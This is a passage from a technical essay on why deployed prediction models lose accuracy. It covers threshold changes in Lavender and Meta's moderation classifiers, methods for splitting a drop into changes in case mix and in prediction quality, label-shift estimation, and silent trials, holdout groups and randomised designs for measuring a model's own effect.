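A new random sample of 300 from the whole list would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, far too wide to distinguish 75% from 76.5%. Yet the lower threshold puts more than twice as many people on the list by mistake. The length of the list is a clue to what happened but doesn't prove it, because displacement could also push more civilians above an unchanged threshold. The operators know whether they lowered the threshold, but they can't tell from the overall precision how much of the drop it caused.

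For that they need fresh samples from each range of ratings.

| | Precision above the old threshold | Precision between the new and old thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 90% | 60% |
| Phones change hands | 76.5% | Not on the list |
| Both | 76.5% | 51% |

They also need samples from different dates. If the only sample from the lower range was taken late and shows a precision of 51%, nobody can tell whether precision in that range fell from 60% or was always that low. The check that the officers described covered only people whom Lavender had already selected, so it would have provided no baseline for lower ratings. A sample of 300 cases would also be too small to break down by range. Split evenly over ten ranges, it would leave 30 cases in each, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at a precision of 90%.

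Restoring the old threshold would bring precision back to 90% in the first scenario. It would not correct errors caused by phones that had changed hands, because someone would still have to find out who was now carrying each one. The officers did not mention any samples broken down by rating and date, so it is not known how much each kind of change affected Lavender.

### Meta's thresholds after October 2023

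Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has confirmed that it lowered the thresholds of some of its classifiers during the same war. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described the change in December 2023. When violent and graphic posts surged after 7 October, Meta reduced the confidence these classifiers needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza automatically. The change applied to all languages and covered Meta's rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It made Meta less likely to miss posts that broke the rules but more likely to remove posts that did not. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

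A surge in rule-breaking posts can justify a lower threshold for removal. If the share of posts that break a rule rises from 1% to 3%, and rule-breaking and permitted posts each look as they did before, a post that scores 60% on a previously calibrated classifier now has an 82% chance of breaking the rule. A company that wants to be 80% sure before removing a post could then remove posts that score 60%. But war also brings more permitted footage that looks much like the forbidden kind, posted by people who want to document or condemn what is happening. If that footage also triples, a post that scores 60% still has a 60% chance of breaking the rule, and the lower threshold produces more mistaken removals. Meta said it made the change because it prioritized safety.

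The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. Meta's automated systems removed the video, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. Meta later restored it with a warning screen. The Board thought that Meta's lower threshold for automatic removal might have contributed to the mistake. But the decision does not give the video's score, which may have been high enough for removal under the old threshold too. The appeal could not reveal the error because it relied on the classifiers again.

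In the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the population changed while the input stayed the same. Meta had stored videos of the kidnappings so that its systems could remove identical copies, partly out of concern that people would share them to celebrate the attack. It then saw families, news organisations and the Israeli government sharing the same footage to condemn the attack and raise awareness. The original rule ignored purpose, so these removals were still correct. From about 20 October Meta allowed such posts from selected accounts, and on 16 November it extended the exception to everyone, though only for new posts. Removing the same video, shared for the same purpose, could therefore be correct in October and a false positive in late November.

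Meta told the Board that it keeps rule-breaking content for a year. It could therefore have asked human reviewers to judge samples of removed posts, grouped by score and date, against one fixed version of the rules. The Board's decisions give no error rates from before or after the change.

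## Splitting a change in accuracy into its parts

An organisation whose classifier has become less accurate usually has records of the cases it used for validation and the cases it has handled since. If both sets include true outcomes, it can estimate how much of the drop came from a different mix of cases and how much from the model doing worse on similar cases.

### Two groups and two answers

Suppose a model serves two groups. At validation, group A made up 80% of the cases and had an error rate of 5%, while group B made up 20% and had an error rate of 20%. Now the groups are equal in size, A's error rate is unchanged, and B's is 26%. The total error rate has risen 7.5 percentage points, from 8% to 15.5%.

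An analyst can isolate the effect of the mix by changing the group sizes and leaving the error rates alone. The overall error rate would then be 12.5%, so the mix accounts for 4.5 points of the increase and worse prediction in B for the other 3.0. If the analyst instead changes only B's error rate first, the overall rate is 9.2%, so worse prediction accounts for 1.2 points and the mix for 6.3.

The two answers differ by 1.8 points because each change lowers accuracy more when the other has already been made. Six extra points of error in B lower overall accuracy more once B is larger, and the calculation assigns all of this joint effect to whichever change the analyst makes second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each change's effect over the possible orders.

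| | Due to the mix | Due to worse prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changed first | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Error rates changed first | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Shapley average | 5.4 | 2.1 |

Both orders are legitimate, but they measure different things. The total would be 12.5% if only the mix had changed, and 9.2% if only B's error rate had. The Shapley figures are a compromise that describes neither situation. The choice can matter in practice. A bank that investigates a model whenever worse prediction accounts for more than 2.5 points would do so only if it used the first row.

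One solution is to fix the order in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes this for credit scores. The bank first checks whether sampling noise could explain the drop, then adjusts for the mix of loan products, and then for borrowers' characteristics. It treats any remaining drop as consistent with "model drift". A fixed order makes reviews comparable, but the remainder also includes anything the earlier steps missed, so it is a reason to investigate the model, not proof of a fault. Wang tested the procedure only in simulations.

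### Comparing only the cases both populations share

Real models have far too many combinations of inputs to treat each as a group, and some combinations occur in only one of the populations. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky address both problems by comparing the model's old and new performance on a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both populations.

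Let L₀(x) be the model's average loss on validation cases with inputs x, and L₁(x) its average loss on later cases with the same inputs. The change in loss is the sum of three terms:

R(P₁) − R(P₀) = {E_S[L₀(x)] − E_P₀[L₀(x)]} + E_S[L₁(x) − L₀(x)] + {E_P₁[L₁(x)] − E_S[L₁(x)]}

The subscript on each average E shows which mix of inputs it uses. The first term is large if the familiar cases that remain common are harder than the old average. The middle term measures the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the mix held constant. The last term is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent at validation.

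Nobody can draw cases from S directly, because it is an artificial population with density

s(x) ∝ p₀(x) p₁(x) / [p₀(x) + p₁(x)]

To reweight real cases, the analyst trains an auxiliary classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs. With equal numbers of each, the analyst weights every old case by its estimated probability of being new, and every new case by its estimated probability of being old. Cases that the classifier can easily place in one population get little weight in the comparison.

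In the two-group example, a case from A has a 38% probability of being new and a case from B has a 71% probability. The weights produce a shared population that is 68% A and 32% B. The three terms are then 1.8, 1.9 and 3.8 points. The first and third come from the change in mix and add up to about 5.6 points, while the second comes from worse prediction. This split is close to the Shapley average, but it is also a convention, and a different definition of S would give somewhat different numbers.

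Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three terms were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 points, with standard errors of 0.66, 0.97 and 0.68. (The terms add up to 8.4 rather than 9 because the two accuracies are rounded.) Most of the drop therefore came from the second term, the change in the relation between inputs and employment.

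The researchers knew why, because they had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Marylanders are more educated on average, so a person with the same recorded characteristics is more likely to have a degree in Maryland than in West Virginia, which affects their chance of having a job. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia data, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

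A large last term calls for a different remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The last term was 17.2 points, and the others were close to zero. The training data contained nobody over 25, so the remedy was to collect data on older people. In another case, the training data included older people but had too many young ones, and reweighting the data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%.

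In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models of income, health insurance, traffic accidents and other outcomes. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of populations, and in 87% of these pairs the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop. Most of the comparisons were between places, so the figure may not apply to one population followed over time. In the one real comparison over time that they describe in detail, from 2010 to 2017, the changed relation accounted for only 13% of a 6.4-point drop.

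### Shapley attribution over a causal graph

An analyst may want to know which inputs changed, as well as how much the mix mattered overall. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph describes the population as a set of mechanisms, each the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. In a hospital, one mechanism could be the distribution of age and another the distribution of vital signs given age.

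The method then estimates what the model's loss would be if only some of the mechanisms had changed, for every possible set of mechanisms. It makes these estimates by reweighting old cases, again using classifiers that tell old cases from new ones. Each mechanism then gets a Shapley value, a measure from game theory, which is the average loss it adds when it changes, over all orders in which the mechanisms could change. The values add up to the total change in loss, and a mechanism that has not changed gets zero. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 sets to evaluate, so larger graphs require approximations.

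Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients in the Midwest and tested it on 250 patients in the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. The researchers had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should matter. After they added more older Midwestern patients to the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 37%.

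How the method divides the change depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Suppose a model predicts y as half of x, and its average squared error rises by 1.0. This could happen because x causes y and the average of x has risen from 0 to 2, or because y causes x and the average of y has risen from 0 to 2. Zhang and colleagues show that the error rises by the same amount in both cases. The method should attribute the whole rise to the mechanism for x in the first case and to the mechanism for y in the second. Records alone generally can't establish which way an arrow points, so someone has to supply the direction. The method also assumes that the records include every variable in the graph.

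Few organisations know the full graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for one by testing simpler hypotheses. Its method, SHIFT, changes the mix first and the relation second. It looks for any sizeable subgroup in which either change has made the model much worse, then tests whether a few variables could explain the decline.

The researchers used SHIFT on a model that predicts hospital readmissions, whose accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves mostly disadvantaged patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both kinds of change. But the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the change in mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup, so part of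 the apparent difference between patients came from data processing.

SHIFT keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless a test rules it out, so small datasets can leave many candidates. The tests can also miss harmful changes. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only 56% of the time, although the standard methods tested alongside it did worse.

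### Estimating a new base rate without new labels

True outcomes can take years to arrive, as with loan defaults, but an organisation has its model's outputs immediately. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate a new base rate from them. If b is the base rate, then

share flagged = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

The analyst takes sensitivity and specificity from validation, observes the share flagged, and solves for b. The earlier formula for the share of AI text in circulation is the same equation rearranged.

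The classifier from the first section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so at a base rate of 10% it flags 13.5% of cases. If it now flags 6.7%, the estimated base rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. The analyst can then calculate, without collecting new outcomes, that precision has fallen to 27%.

With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each class, and the coefficients come from the validation confusion table. Every class in the new population must also appear in the validation data, and the model's outputs must differ enough between classes for the equations to have one solution. If the classifier is weak, a small error in the share flagged produces a large error in the estimated base rate. When sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, for example, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged produces an error of ten points in the base rate.

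The method assumes label shift, which means that the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before. Suppose instead that the base rate is still 10%, but a new variant of the disease has reduced sensitivity to 22%. The classifier again flags 6.7% of people, so the analyst again concludes that the base rate has fallen to 2%. This time the base rate has not changed, and the classifier is missing 78% of cases.

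A model that outputs probabilities allows a partial check of the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the new distribution of scores must be a mixture of the old distributions for positives and negatives, so if no mixture fits, the assumption is false. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption true, because sick people who no longer show the usual signs can get the same scores as healthy people.

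Some estimators use more of the information in the classifier's outputs but keep the same assumption. Expectation-maximisation, a long-established approach, adjusts every predicted probability to a guess at the base rate, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. It has outperformed the confusion-table method when the probabilities are well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports a further improvement on two standard image datasets.

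In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's accuracy itself without new outcomes. They reweight validation cases so that the distributions of each input and of the model's predictions match those in the new population, while keeping the weights as even as possible. They report 30–70% better estimates of the new error than earlier methods. Their method assumes that some single model could do well on both populations, but it doesn't require pure covariate shift or pure label shift.

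Without such a restriction, the problem has no solution. In the two-group example, reweighting to the new mix would give an estimate of 12.5%. If the inputs within each group look the same as before, the other 3 points can't be detected from unlabelled cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about how a model performs on each class, and recommends auditing a sample of new cases with true labels. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the precision wanted, so halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many labels.

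### Comparing the old model with a fresh one

If the error rate within a group has risen, the model may be making avoidable mistakes, or the cases may have become harder to predict. A decomposition into mix and relation does not separate these two causes. If group membership is the only input in the two-group example, the model must make the same prediction for everyone in B. That prediction is wrong for 26% of them, but the opposite one would be wrong for 74%. No model with this input could do better, so the excess error is zero, even though the decomposition attributes up to 3.0 points to worse prediction.

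To estimate excess error, an analyst can train a fresh model on part of the new data, using the same inputs, and compare its loss with the deployed model's on the rest. The difference estimates E(P₁), the deployed model's excess error on the new population. Repeating the comparison with data from the time of validation estimates E(P₀), the model error. The table gives three situations that produce the same rise from 8% to 15.5%.

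| | Harder cases only | Population change made the model wrong | Model wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old population, deployed model | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Old population, best alternative | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| New population, deployed model | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| New population, fresh model | 15.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Model error, in points | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Excess error now, in points | 0 | 3 | 3 |

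Replacing the model would help in the last two situations but not in the first, where the organisation needs better inputs or has to accept a higher error rate. Only the comparison on old data distinguishes the last two. In the final column, the whole rise of 7.5 points comes from harder cases, and the error caused by the model itself has not changed.

Liu and colleagues express the gap as relative regret, which is the deployed model's loss divided by the best achievable loss on the new population, minus one. It is 24% in the middle column. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes the same comparison exactly, using data simulated from a known formula. In the simulation, even the best possible predictor's performance varied as the population changed.

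With real data, a fresh model only approximates the best possible one. If it is much more accurate than the deployed model on cases neither has seen, that is good evidence that the deployed model is making avoidable errors. A small gap is weaker evidence that the deployed model has few avoidable errors, because the fresh model may have had too little training data. In the intensive care study, a model trained only on the 250 Southern patients did worse than one trained on the expanded Midwestern data. An analyst can check whether the fresh model had enough data by training it on half of the new cases and then on all of them. If its accuracy is still improving, the gap probably understates the deployed model's avoidable errors.

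The test set also has to be large enough. Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of cases and the fresh one's error rate is 3 percentage points lower. With 1,000 test cases, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2 points. With 300, it is about 3.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even a precise estimate covers only the current population. A performatively stable model has, by definition, a gap of zero within its own family, even if deploying it has made outcomes worse. If staff have acted on the predictions, the analyst also needs to correct the outcome data for events the staff prevented before using it to train or score either model.

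### When the records are not enough

All of these comparisons need overlap between the populations. Suppose B makes up 1% of 1,000 validation cases and half of the new population. To estimate how the model would have done on the new mix, the analyst has to use ten old cases to represent half of the new population. If B's error rate was about 20%, the margin of error on the overall estimate is about 12 percentage points.

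Cai and colleagues' shared distribution avoids such extreme weights, but it measures something different. In this example S would be 97% group A, so the middle term would barely reflect B. The method does not work if the populations have no cases in common. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proposes a measure of concept shift that remains defined without overlap, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) develops the idea further. Both pair old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then compare the outcomes within each pair. The further apart the paired inputs are, the more a difference in outcomes may reflect the difference in inputs rather than a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

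An unrecorded variable can make a change in the population look like a change in the model's performance. Suppose group B contains easy cases with an error rate of 14% and hard cases with an error rate of 44%. If the share of hard cases in B rises from 20% to 40%, B's error rate rises from 20% to 26%, even though the error rate for each kind of case stays the same. An analyst who can tell easy cases from hard ones would attribute all 7.5 points of the drop in overall accuracy to the change in mix, while one who can't would attribute between 1.2 and 3.0 of those points to worse prediction.

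Liu and colleagues found a real example in a model that predicts income. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and a change in the relation between inputs and income accounted for 89% of the drop. When they added a variable for how well people speak English, the drop shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

The split also depends on how a model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same satellite images and labels, and both lost about 7 points of accuracy on the newer images. For the classifier with standard training, nearly all of the loss came from a change in the mix of image features. The other was trained to find features that look alike in the older and newer images, and 5.3 points of its loss came from a changed relation between features and labels.

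More data of the same kind will not make up for unrecorded variables. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors mostly reserve for severe illness. If severe illness becomes more common, the recorded link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before. When nobody records severity, the data cannot establish that the treatment's effect has stayed the same. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly argues that, for text, adjusting for what a language model can observe corrects only part of the shift.

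The recorded outcomes may change too, because different people or rules determine them. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using scans of 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. When they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's, Shapley attribution assigned an average loss of 7.4 points in overlap to the change of annotator and 1.6 to the scans. When they tested on a new imaging centre instead, it assigned 6.5 points to the scans and 2.6 to the annotations. On average, the larger loss was attributed to what the researchers had changed, but results varied so much between comparisons (by 8.9 points around the average of 7.4, for example) that a single attribution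 could be far off.

Changes in labelling can also distort the fresh-model comparison. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease, a fresh model learns the new definition and the old model appears faulty. If clerks start recording 5% of yes-or-no outcomes wrongly, at random, a true error rate of 8% appears as 12.2%. The fresh model's error rate rises in much the same way, so the gap between the models stays small and the cases seem harder. To detect either problem, the organisation can have the same reviewers relabel a sample of old and new cases under one definition.

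Dependence on order gets worse as more mechanisms change, since five mechanisms can change in 120 different orders. Gordaliza and colleagues use Shapley values to average over the orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) does the same when tracing a change in a variable's average to the mechanisms behind it. Averaging removes the need to choose an order, but the range across orders should be reported too. In the two-group example, the part attributed to worse prediction ranges from 1.2 to 3.0 points.

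### Why the split does not identify the cause

Even a perfect split would not show whether an organisation's own model had changed the population. The error rate in B could have risen because people in B learned to game the model, because a new law changed their outcomes, or because another company's software changed their inputs. If these causes produce the same records, every method in this section gives the same result.

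Knowing the kind of change is also not enough to identify its cause. A changed relation between inputs and outcomes can come from gaming or a payment pause, and a changed mix of cases can come from a triage system or an ageing population. A causal graph, which describes how the variables affect one another, can locate a change in the mechanism that produces the outcome, but what altered that mechanism may lie outside the graph.

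To isolate the model's influence, the organisation needs to know about a third population, P₁′, the one that would exist now if it had never deployed the model:

R(P₁) − R(P₀) = [R(P₁) − R(P₁′)] + [R(P₁′) − R(P₀)]

R is the loss of the same model in every term, so R(P₁′) is the loss it would have if it scored cases without anyone seeing or acting on the scores. The first bracket is the endogenous part of the change, and the second is the exogenous part. The model's deployment accounts for 1.5 of the 7.5 points if its error rate on P₁′ would be 14%, and for 6.5 points if that rate would be 9%.

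Ordinary records contain P₀ and P₁ but not P₁′, though they can still make one explanation more plausible. A rise in errors suggests an outside cause if it began before deployment or is just as large in regions where nobody uses the model. Scores bunched just above a cutoff suggest adaptation. A randomised comparison gives much stronger evidence, because regions differ in other ways and several changes can happen at once.

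## Experiments that isolate the model's own effect

An organisation can find out what would have happened without its model by withholding the model's output in some cases or varying it at random.

| Design | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running before launch | Validation results and live results that nobody sees | Exogenous change since validation, and errors that validation missed |
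| Holdout group | Cases with and without the model's output in the same period | Effect of showing the output |
| Staggered rollout | Sites that have the model and sites still waiting for it | Effect of introducing the model at a site |
| Randomised predictions | Cases given one prediction and cases given another | Effect of the prediction itself |
| Randomised thresholds | Cases with similar scores, only some of them flagged | Effect of a flag on borderline cases |

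### Silent running

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody sees its predictions, so it cannot influence the outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a London children's hospital. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them.

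Silent running can also reveal faults that don't show up in historical data. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vital signs, which have one timestamp for when they were measured and another for when they were entered into the records. A model trained using the measurement times may depend on values that have not yet been entered when it has to make a live prediction.

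The length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and 2% of them die within six months, a trial that needs 100 deaths must enrol patients for five months, then follow the last of them for six more. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers run them in widely different ways.

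A silent trial provides a baseline, but it cannot show how staff will respond to the predictions. A hospital also cannot simply repeat the trial later with a new version of the model, because by then the old version's alerts are affecting outcomes.

### A holdout group

Suppose that in a silent trial, 40% of the patients a model flags have the event it predicts. The hospital then launches the model but withholds the alert for a random sample of flagged patients. Two years later, the event rate is 30% in this holdout group and 15% among flagged patients whose alerts doctors see.

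The total fall is 25 percentage points:

40 − 15 = (40 − 30) + (30 − 15) = 10 + 15

The model did not cause the first 10 points of the drop, because the rate also fell where doctors saw no alerts. The other 15 points are the model's effect. The same model flagged the patients in both groups at the same threshold, and doctors saw alerts for a random subset of them, so a general improvement in care would affect both groups.

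Among patients with alerts, the model's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 15%, but it would be 30% if the alerts had not affected outcomes. If the model still predicts a 40% risk for these patients, it overestimates their risk without an alert by 10 points, not 25. Recalibrating it to 15% could stop the alerts, as in the earlier example of retraining on averted outcomes.

The holdout group does not show why the first 10 points disappeared. Care may have improved, or the flagged patients may be less ill than before. The hospital can investigate by comparing the holdout group's records with those from the silent trial, using the decomposition methods in the previous section. The holdout group directly gives the event rate without alerts, whereas the correction formula for averted outcomes requires an estimate of the treatment's effect.

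The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Measuring an effect precisely takes more patients than detecting it. With 118 patients in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 10.5 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 520 patients per group. If the alerts lowered the rate only from 30% to 27%, the hospital would need about 3,550 patients per group to detect the difference.

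### The cost of withholding a useful model

In the example, about 18 of the 118 patients in the holdout group have an event that an alert would have prevented. The hospital doesn't know this in advance, but the better the evidence for a model, the harder it is to justify withholding its alerts.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that having no holdout group can be worse than having one. If risks change over time, a model that is never updated becomes inaccurate for everyone, and one retrained on data in which interventions averted some outcomes underestimates risk. A holdout group confines the harm to its own members and provides data unaffected by the model for training the next version.

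Their proof assumes that risks change gradually and that predictions become steadily more accurate with more training data. Under these assumptions, the total cost of imperfect predictions grows with the population N as N^(2/3) if the hospital uses a holdout group and updates the model more often in larger populations. Without a holdout group, the cost grows at least in proportion to N. In a population eight times as large, the cost would be about four times as high with a holdout group and at least eight times as high without one.

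A larger holdout group improves the next model but leaves more people without the current one. If n of N people are in the group, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The researchers applied this to ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best size was 10,271, or about 2.6%. A second method of estimation gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little. The researchers did not have the original patient data and used synthetic data designed to resemble it.

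A hospital can't avoid the problem by using patients who had a score but no treatment. Those patients differ from the rest because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout group can't be used where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. They consider a holdout group easier to defend for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay, and where doctors already identify most cases without help.

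### Staff who learn from the model

Doctors who see alerts for some patients may learn to recognise similar patients in the holdout group. If this lowered the holdout group's event rate from 30% to 25%, the hospital would attribute 10 percentage points of the total drop to the model and 15 to outside causes, when the correct figures are 15 and 10.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning staff to one group or the other, so that nobody treats patients with and without scores. In practice, this often means randomising whole wards or hospitals. It requires more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital contributes 50 flagged patients and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between hospitals, the required number per group rises from 118 to

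118 × (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 234

or five hospitals in each group. Even then, staff who move between hospitals can take what they have learned with them.

### Staggered rollout

If every site will eventually get the model, an organisation can randomise the order in which they get it, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Here is an example with two groups of hospitals, showing the event rate among patients the model flags.

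| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early hospitals | 40% (no alerts) | 20% (alerts) | 15% (alerts) |
| Late hospitals | 40% (no alerts) | 35% (no alerts) | 15% (alerts) |

Between the first two periods, the rate falls by 20 points in the early hospitals and by 5 in the late ones. The 5-point fall has causes other than the model, so the model accounts for the remaining 15 points in the early hospitals. A before-and-after comparison of the early hospitals alone would have attributed all 20 points to the model.

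By the third period, every hospital has the model, so none are left for comparison. The rate in the early hospitals falls by another 5 points, which could be due to further change unrelated to the model or to the model's effect growing as staff get used to it. A permanent holdout group would distinguish the two.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews deployments evaluated with different designs. A before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a sepsis model in San Diego, found that in-hospital mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, but other changes in care during the 850-day study could have contributed. A stepped-wedge trial of a digital early warning system found no change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay. In a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN, another early warning system, mortality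 was 35.6% lower with the system. The randomised trials show that such designs can find a large effect or none, but the results do not show how much the choice of design matters, because the models and hospitals differed.

### When a whole market adapts

A holdout group of individuals cannot measure how people adapt to a model if they respond to its existence and not just to their own result. Suppose a lender ignores the credit score for a random 5% of applicants. Applicants do not know in advance who will be in this group, so all of them have already raised their scores to reach the published threshold. The lender can compare the two groups to measure the effect of its decisions, but not the effect of this adaptation, which is the same in both.

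Something similar happens when people influence one another. A driver who doesn't see a navigation service's recommendations still gets stuck in the traffic they cause. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that changing one person's prediction can therefore have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone.

To measure adaptation, the lender would have to introduce the scoring rule only in randomly chosen regions. The regions must be separate enough that applicants in one do not learn the rule from those in another. Competitors may also use several similar models in the regions without this lender's model, which complicates the comparison. If a tool such as ChatGPT reaches every region at once, there may be no region left for comparison.

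### Randomising predictions and thresholds

A more direct test is to assign the predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before training a model. For each case, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to predict 0 or 1, then waits for the outcome. A chi-squared test then compares the frequencies of outcomes in the two groups to show whether the prediction affected the outcome.

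The coin toss is essential because an expert would predict default for riskier people, who would probably default more often even if the predictions had no influence.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive a formula for the minimum number of cases. For outcome rates of 30% and 15%, it gives about 60 per group, roughly half the 118 calculated above. But with 60, the expected difference is only just significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. In their simulations, 10 cases per group were enough when the prediction changed the outcome rate drastically, but even 10,000 were too few to detect a tiny effect reliably.

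The test assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a prediction of default made half of the borrowers 10 percentage points more likely to default and the other half 10 percentage points less likely, the average default rate would not change and the test would detect no effect.

Random predictions are also unacceptable in many settings. A lender would have to set interest rates at random, which current regulation does not allow, according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. Randomising only near the threshold is easier to defend. A hospital that normally sends alerts above a risk of 30% could toss a coin for patients between 25% and 35%, and apply the usual rule to everyone else. The benefit of an alert is least certain for these patients, so withholding it does less harm. The measured effect applies only to them, though, and may be quite different for a patient with a 70%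 risk.

### Learning from logged predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when an organisation can estimate the effect of predictions without a new experiment. Their method requires a log of each person's features x, the prediction ŷ and the outcome y. An analyst trains a second model to predict y from both x and ŷ, then uses it to estimate the outcomes that a different model's predictions would produce.

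Records collected under the original model generally can't isolate the effect of its predictions if it always gives the same prediction for the same features. Suppose the true relation is y = 0.5x + 0.5ŷ and the model predicts ŷ = x. Then every record has y = x, no matter how many are collected. The data fit equally well if the prediction has no influence (y = x) or if it determines the outcome completely (y = ŷ). But if a new model predicted 0 for someone with x = 1, the true outcome would be 0.5, while y = x implies 1 and y = ŷ implies 0.

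Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered.

- The predictions contain some randomness. If people with x = 1 sometimes get a prediction of 0.5 and sometimes 1.5, their average outcomes are 0.75 and 1.25, which reveals that each unit of prediction adds 0.5. The noise may already be there for another reason, such as protecting privacy. The new model's predictions must be ones that the old model could also have made for the same person.
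- The model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If that relation is a straight line but the model predicts ŷ = x², any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
- The predictions are discrete, such as "accept" and "reject". People just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so a jump in their outcomes is probably due to the prediction. This is known as a regression discontinuity design.

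The second situation requires the direct relation to be linear, which the analyst cannot confirm from the log. If the relation is curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute the curve to the predictions. The third requires everything else to change smoothly around the threshold. To apply the result to people far from the threshold, the analyst must also assume that the effects of features and predictions add together.

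The researchers tested the method on census data with simulated effects of predictions. When the effect was not identifiable, the second model performed worse with the predictions included than without them, even with 200,000 records. With even a small amount of added noise, a more complex original model, or rounded predictions, the second model was about as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new deployment.

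The method assumes that predictions alter outcomes but not features, so it doesn't apply when applicants game their inputs. It also assumes that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually, because estimates become less reliable the more the new predictions differ from the old ones. The method also requires recorded predictions, and they note that benchmark datasets rarely include them.

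### Detecting a change in who turns up

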